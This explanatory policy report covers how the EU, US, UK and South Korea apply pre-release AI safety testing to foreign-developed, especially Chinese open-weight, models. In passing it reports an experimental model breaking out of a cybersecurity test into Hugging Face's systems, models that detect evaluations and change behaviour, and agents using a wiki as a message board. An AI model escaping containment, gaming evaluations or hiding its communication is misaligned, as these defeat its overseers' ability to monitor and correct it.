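# Applying national pre-release AI safety tests to models developed abroad

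## What changes when the model comes from another country?

Pre-release testing of an AI model means measuring its dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards before the public can use it. The developer, an independent auditor or a government may run the tests. Several governments now test the most capable models themselves or require developers to do it. But many of the models their citizens use come from companies in other countries, and when a rule was written for a firm with offices in the capital, it may be unclear who must comply if the firm is in Beijing or San Francisco. A model counts as foreign-developed here if the company that trained it is based outside the country that wants the test. This definition doesn't depend on where the model later runs, though that location greatly affects what a regulator can do.

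### What the tests look for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a good public account of government testing. The institute (UK AISI), the British government body that evaluates AI models, has examined more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. In cybersecurity, its testers check whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code and how it performs on simulated networks. In chemistry and biology, they give it questions that PhD holders have also answered, and they have it write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. They also measure how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. In one such study, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

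Other tests concern escape from human control. UK AISI measures whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and whether it can "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model did break out of a cybersecurity test and get into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for downloading models, as Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

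Testers also assess safeguards by measuring how much work it takes to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, and it found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, so the capability scores are well out of date. The list of dangers is less dated. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an opinion article from the summer of 2026, finds cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control in all the American testing proposals it surveys.

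Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the point of early testing was to find and fix vulnerabilities before a system is in wide use. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a flaw found later by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but neither is possible for copies that others have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from releasing models for download as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and its priorities include testing for worst-case misuse before release, partly by deliberately retraining the model to cause harm.

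Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe, but it isn't proof. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while its weights stay on servers that the developer or another company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually on a model hub such as Hugging Face, so others can run and modify the model. People often loosely call these models "open source", though the developers seldom publish the training data.

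The distinction between hosted and open-weight models matters for testing because many safeguards are not in the weights. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, runs its Fable 5 model alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such filters out. That leaves the model's trained habit of refusing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples switched that off. So a test of a hosted service covers the model together with its filters, while a useful test of an open-weight model has to cover how the model behaves after malicious users remove its safeguards. It also has to account for derivative models, which other people make by modifying, compressing or further training the original weights.

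### How a foreign model reaches a user

A foreign model reaches users most directly through the developer's own website or app, with the model running on servers abroad. The developer sees each request, can change the safeguards overnight and can shut the model off entirely. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1. The US government was decisive in both the suspension and the return. The release was reversible, but regulators in other countries, such as France or South Korea, did not control whether their own users had access.

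A domestic cloud company can also run the model on its own machines and sell access. For a closed model, it needs a contract with the developer, such as those Anthropic has with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For an open-weight model, it can download the weights, subject to the licence. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes early talks in which Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, sought up to 30% of what those three American companies would earn from hosting it. Whatever the terms, the regulator has a large domestic company to deal with.

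The user can also download the weights and run them on a private machine or on rented computing power. From then on, the developer cannot see what the user does, repair the copy or recall it.

A foreign model is least visible when it reaches users through a domestic product. Thomson Reuters built its document-review model, Thomson-1, on an adapted version of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Few of those guests are probably aware of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out in its report on American companies' use of Chinese models that a model can pass through several such products under new names without anyone disclosing its origin.

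| Route | Who controls the running model | Whom a domestic regulator can order to act | Can anyone reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website or app, run from abroad | The foreign developer | The developer, if it has staff, assets or a representative in the country; otherwise only intermediaries such as app stores | Yes, but the developer or its home government decides |
| Domestic cloud company hosts the weights | The cloud company, within its contract or licence | The cloud company | Yes on that service; if the weights are public, copies remain elsewhere |
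| Direct download | Whoever holds the copy | The model hub, if it is within reach, and users one at a time | Future downloads from that hub, yes; existing copies, no |
| Domestic product built on the model | The company selling the product | That company, if the regulator knows which model is inside | Product by product, sometimes slowly |

The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing a single Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

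The routes also affect what "before release" can mean. A developer can launch a hosted model in one country and hold it back in another, so a national authority can reasonably ask for a test before the launch on its own territory. But once a developer posts weights on a global hub, the model is available in every country at once, and a national test comes before release only if the foreign developer chose to wait for it. Kimi K3, for instance, was available as a hosted model for eleven days before Moonshot published its weights, so a government without early access had that long to examine it before copies spread.

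### Four different demands

"Mandatory testing" can mean any of four requirements, which place quite different burdens on a developer abroad.

A country might demand that developers let government testers examine unreleased models. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff to work with the evaluators. Such access doesn't in itself give the government power to block a release. But it requires trust, because the developer shows its most valuable product to a state agency. A Chinese company might well hesitate to show its model to an American agency, as might an American company with a Chinese agency. If a model's weights are published, the government can test it without the developer's help, but only after release.

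A government could also require the developer to run the tests and report the results. OpenAI did something like this with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a rule costs the government little and is the easiest for a company to satisfy from abroad, but the regulator has to decide how far to trust a report on work done in another jurisdiction.

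Having a third party audit the model removes part of that doubt. Just Security describes two American versions. Under the proposed Great American AI Act, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would run a network of vetted auditors. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body like FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. For a foreign developer, the difficult questions are who vets the auditor and whether the auditor can access the model before release.

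Approval before release is the most demanding of the four, because the model stays off the market until an authority approves it. China already requires this for AI services offered to its public. Foreign and domestic developers must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's content controls, which is different from testing for weapons or cyberattack risks.

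Approval differs from the others in what happens when a developer ignores the request. A developer that refuses access, skips its own tests or turns the auditor away has broken a rule, and the government must find a way to penalise a company it may not be able to reach. Under an approval rule, a model whose developer doesn't respond has no permission, and the government can act against whoever is offering it inside the country. Just Security's own proposal combines testing with approval. Models from any country could enter the American market after passing an assessment, and could be removed if later tests found a flaw. This is a market-access condition, a rule that a product may be offered in a country only once it has met a stated requirement. Its effectiveness depends on whether the government can keep unapproved models out, and the table suggests that this ability varies considerably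 by route.

### How much of the AI in use is foreign

In the United States, home of the leading closed models, how widely foreign models are used depends heavily on what one counts. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of competing models, ranks them by tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla finding that Hall cites. A month earlier, Chinese models held all five top places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

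Developers who use such a marketplace are presumably the most likely to shop around on price, so these rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of all use. Among businesses, by contrast, Nolan reports that Anthropic had 43.5% of the market and OpenAI 39.7% in July 2026, based on figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its customers' spending. Only 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

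Spending is a poor measure of how much people use models they can download for free. Mozilla estimates that open models from all countries account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer, although DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. A regulator that relied on company accounts to find foreign models would miss both firms.

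Download counts, by contrast, overstate use, since one organisation can fetch the same files many times, but Qwen's lead is still large enough to be meaningful. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. (Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion includes other platforms, and accounts disagree on whether it covers six months or all time.) Hugging Face also held 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 more added each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. A rule that required a fresh test for every derivative would therefore create about 200 new cases a day from Qwen alone. Researchers also lean towards Chinese models, which accounted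 for 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Nearly everyone outside the United States and China uses AI models from one of the two. Singapore's national AI programme relies on Qwen, and Huawei distributes the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, across Africa, according to a Stanford analysis summarised by The Decoder. Some other countries have notable developers of their own, but American models are still foreign there. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* lists Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea, along with several Japanese companies and the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates.

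Britain's testing body, UK AISI, is one of the best-funded in the world, and much of what it tests comes from abroad. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models in which UK AISI has found major safety gaps. Claude is clearly foreign, since Anthropic is an American company, but Gemini is harder to classify because Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London.

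## How does the EU apply its rules to developers outside the EU?

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a European law that covered only European companies would miss most of the models that Europeans use. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, applies to models offered in the EU, almost regardless of where the developer is based. Article 2, in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU. General-purpose models are those that can do a wide range of tasks competently, such as Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules for these models.

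### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

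The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store, a cloud service and an upload to a public hub for download. The guidelines don't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. (Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to July 18, 2026, exactly a year after these. That may be a slip, but a new version could have changed some of the details.)

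When a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider. So when Moonshot posts the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face and Europeans can download them, Moonshot has placed a model on the EU market, even if it has no staff or servers in Europe. The Act applies only to models supplied as part of a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover a student who shares a hobby project. It also excludes models that exist solely for scientific research.

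A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into software that it sells in France. The European Commission treats the model as being on the EU market from that sale, and the Chinese developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU, for example in its licence. The Singaporean company then becomes the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

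A developer could stay out of Europe. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, thought that large multinationals were unlikely to do so permanently, and that most commercial American models might follow the EU's rules whatever American law required. That seems plausible for companies with European revenue to protect, but less so for a developer that earns nothing in Europe and gives its model weights away.

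### From the compute threshold to the test

The duty to test applies only to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's press release on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. Providers estimate the figure themselves, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

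Outsiders can make a rough estimate too, if the developer publishes enough about the model. Training takes about six operations per token of training text for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process that token). DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. Newer Chinese models may well have used more. Still, a compute threshold can miss a capable model if its developer trains efficiently.

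When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique known as distillation, the European Commission also doesn't require it to count the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission can still designate the small model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and it doesn't need the developer's agreement.

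A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, so notification may be due months before release. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute, but not that its safeguards remove the risk. Its other duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

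Foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU who answers to the regulator on their behalf. Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires them to do this by written mandate before the model goes on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeps the documents available to the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office but leaves it without a European contact for the developers it most needs to reach. Fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models fall on the provider, not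 the representative.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement, but only for companies above a certain size. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The EU has no such minimum. Korea also holds the company more closely responsible for its representative than the EU does, because a breach by the representative counts as a breach by the company. However, the maximum fine for failing to appoint one is only 30 million won, around $20,000. The Korean criteria suit a hosted chatbot with millions of registered users better than a small laboratory that publishes weights and has no count of who runs them.

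Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Many of the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and the European Commission warns that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

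The EU AI Act makes developers responsible for testing their models. The EU does not approve models before release, so a developer that has notified the Commission, appointed a representative and done its evaluations can launch without waiting for an answer. This makes the Act closer to a test-and-report rule than to China's approval system. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, so later updates by the same developer don't count as new models. The developer must still assess those updates, and the Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the model's life, with more thorough work before key decisions.

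### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers of freely available models are exempt from only some duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which ones, and the exemption differs most between models below the systemic-risk level and those above it.

| Duty | Free open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
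| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

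A foreign developer of a free model below the systemic-risk level must therefore have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but doesn't have to name anyone in Europe whom the AI Office could ask about them. By the compute estimate above, V3 would fall into this category unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from any of the duties once its model has systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

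A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, so publishing the weights isn't enough. The European Commission rejects licences that restrict use to research, require a separate agreement above a certain number of users or charge for commercial use. Moonshot's talks with American cloud companies about a share of their Kimi K3 revenue suggest that K3's licence charges for commercial use. If so, K3 would not qualify, and Moonshot would need a European representative regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

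### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained four main powers. The July amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, but did not change these powers.

The first step is usually a request for documents or other information under *Article 91* of the AI Act, which the provider or its representative must answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

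The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers broad access to a model during such an evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers are doing. An American or Chinese company may find it hard to give a foreign authority this much access, and its own government may object, particularly if it regards the model as a strategic asset.

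*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but a provider that refuses one can be fined, so they work much like orders. Under *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also be fined for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

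The procedural rules of July 2026 also let the European Commission order a provider, as an emergency measure, to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. Since the duties to notify and to appoint a representative apply before launch, a developer could in principle infringe the Act, and receive such an order, before its model is available. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, although the Commission needs a reason to act, unlike an authority with an approval rule.

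### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and were written on the assumption that companies had already checked whether their models had systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. Mätzler founded a firm that represents AI providers before the AI Office, so he has direct knowledge of the requests and some commercial interest in urging companies to take them seriously.

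More than 30 providers received requests, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly among them, and that the AI Office asked how they tested for cybersecurity risks and what they did when a model broke out of its test environment. But Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission has not confirmed that OpenAI or Anthropic received requests. It cites a report by Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

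That description would fit a Chinese developer that had little contact with EU regulators, but nobody has publicly confirmed that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot received a request. It is also unclear whether they have appointed representatives. Article 54 requires a representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included no Chinese company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers have signed, but doesn't name those that haven't. On this evidence, nobody outside the AI Office can tell how much the Act has changed Chinese developers' behaviour.

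The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a team this small, the office has to choose its cases. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Other EU bodies can help with the testing. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, as Cornelißen reports.

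The next day a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised recalls in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not announce a case against anyone. OpenAI was also already talking to the Commission and had filed an incident report, so the episode is little evidence of how the power would work on a developer that didn't reply.

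### A developer that ignores the AI Office

Suppose a laboratory outside the EU has no European office, assets or paying customers. It trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, publishes the weights on a hub and does not answer letters from the European Commission. It has placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and it has broken the AI Act in several ways by failing to notify the Commission, appoint a representative or test the model.

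Acting alone, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, and its testers can download and examine the weights. But it can't get the laboratory's test results, training data or explanation of its decisions this way, because there is nobody in Europe to receive an Article 91 request.

The Commission can also fine a laboratory, by up to €15 million if its annual turnover is under €500 million. The courts of EU member states enforce these fines, but only against property within their reach, and courts elsewhere seldom collect another government's penalties. So for now the laboratory could ignore the fine too. It would start to matter if the laboratory later wanted European customers or investors, unless the limitation period for collecting it had expired by then.

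Foreign developers with a European business are easier to reach than laboratories that only publish weights. Alibaba, for example, also owns the shopping site AliExpress, which the Commission fined €550 million in July 2026 over illegal and unsafe goods, as Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026) report. That case arose under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and did not concern AI testing, but it suggests that the Commission is willing to impose large fines on a Chinese group with a European business to lose.

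An order to withdraw the model has the same problem as the fine, because Article 93 is addressed to the provider and the hub that hosts the weights isn't the provider. In ordinary product law, authorities can act against local importers and distributors. The Act recognises both roles, but the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces cover AI systems and not general-purpose models, so an order to the hub would have to rest on other law. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall also cover only AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a downloadable model would require.

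The AI Office can enforce its orders in full against a European company that has become the provider of the model. It can question that company, demand access to its version, order it to stop supplying that version and collect a fine from its bank account. A European company can become the provider in two ways.

One way a European company can take on a model developer's duties, including the tests, is by selling a product that contains the model after the developer has excluded the EU, for example by writing "not for use in the European Union" into the licence. If the developer instead ignores the rules, it remains the provider, and the European company has only the duties that apply to its own product. Perversely, this leaves European customers with fewer duties when a developer ignores the rules than when it excludes the EU, at least until the Commission finds a way to stop the supply.

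The other way is to modify the model heavily. The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the new version if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the laboratory's model, that would be about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. If the European company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about as much as V3 took. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for its version.

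The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. Ordinary adaptations, such as Thomson Reuters' version of Qwen, normally use a tiny fraction of the original compute, and so does retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A European company could publish the laboratory's model with its refusals removed and, going by compute alone, still not count as its provider. Because the compute threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that the company is the provider anyway, on the grounds that the change significantly increases systemic risk. It would then have to persuade a court to disregard the threshold that it gave companies to rely on.

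## Why does American testing leave out most foreign models?

No federal law in the United States requires a safety test before an AI model's release, whether its developer is American or foreign. The government's main pre-release testing programme is voluntary, and according to press reports it covers only closed models from American companies. That excludes the foreign models Americans use most, which are Chinese and open-weight. A bill in Congress would cover foreign developers, but its requirements start at a compute threshold that many of their models probably don't reach.

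### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to write classified benchmarks of AI hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around them. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer of a covered model can then give the government up to 30 days' access before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can help choose those partners. One purpose of the early access is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

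The order covers hacking only, so its tests are much narrower than UK AISI's.

A foreign developer could take part under the order's wording, which refers only to "AI developers" and doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. But because the threshold is classified, a Chinese company might have to show an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency just to learn whether the framework covered it. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so agencies would need another legal basis to make the framework a condition of market access.

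In May 2026, three American companies, Google, Microsoft and xAI, voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

A White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The official confirmed this to reporters on August 3 but gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On September 9, a group of AI policy advocates urged the president to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).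 CBS News reported that it was still secret the next day. Public knowledge of its coverage therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters in early August, and officials may have changed it since.

### Which developers the government asks

The government asks only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia, are exempt. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. They also warned that companies and the White House could disagree about what "state of the art" means.

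*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives a similar account, based on three people familiar with the policy. They described an exemption for open-weight models in general, whereas Ramkumar describes one for open models from American companies. The difference matters little for Moonshot or Alibaba, because both articles describe a framework aimed at American developers. According to Ramkumar, the framework would exclude even a closed model from a French or Canadian company.

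American companies have good reasons to take part in a voluntary programme. Ramkumar reports that industry executives said it would be risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged later, and that OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework. In June, the government's export controls had also led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, showing that Washington could take an American model off the market in days. Moonshot has less to fear because it is based in Beijing. Washington can make it harder for Moonshot to do business with American companies, but can't easily make it switch off a model.

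The White House accord of September 2026 has the same limitation, since all six companies that signed it are American. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists executives from the same six companies at the meeting with President Trump. By December, the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). The accord includes Nvidia, whose open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the testing framework.

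### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering compulsory rules in a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He drew it from a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

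The bill applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started training such a model. To "deploy" a model is to offer it to a third party, in interstate or foreign commerce, to use, modify, copy or build into other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

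None of these definitions depends on a company's nationality. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Beijing company that sells access to American customers would very likely qualify. Publishing weights also fits the definition of deployment well, since people download them to copy and modify. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a laboratory that gives its weights away and has no American customers. The EU's Act explicitly covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity, but the American bill has no equivalent wording.

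What a developer must do depends on its size:

| Developer of a frontier model | Size test over the previous 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report by the time it deploys each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department |
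| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its precautions at least every six months |

A large developer's framework must explain how the developer checks each model for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and how it uses the results to decide on deployment. Smaller developers don't need a framework. Their reports must include assessments only if they were done under a framework, so a small developer could apparently comply with a report that contained no safety tests.

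The bill doesn't require the government to test or approve a model before release. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before deploying a frontier model, which looks a little like a market-access condition. But the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact people, and contains no test results.

The bill also has no provisions written for foreign developers. It wouldn't require them to appoint an American representative, although the EU and South Korea both require a local one, and it wouldn't give importers any duties in their place. Open-weight models aren't exempt. The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If Kimi K3 had met the compute threshold and the reporting duties had been in force, Moonshot would have had to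 submit a report by July 16, when it launched the hosted model, and probably another by July 27, when it published the weights. The penalty for missing either deadline would be up to $1 million a day, but like the EU's fines, it would be hard to collect from a company with no local assets.

In an emergency, the government could act against more people. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its deployment, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. The order would bind the developer and anyone else who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. An American cloud company that hosted K3 under a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot would probably fall into that group, but one that had downloaded the weights without any agreement might not. Unless the Secretary decided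 otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

However, an emergency order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, and the bill doesn't explain how to serve a company without an American office. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future president could still try to ban Chinese models for other reasons, such as alleged theft of intellectual property.

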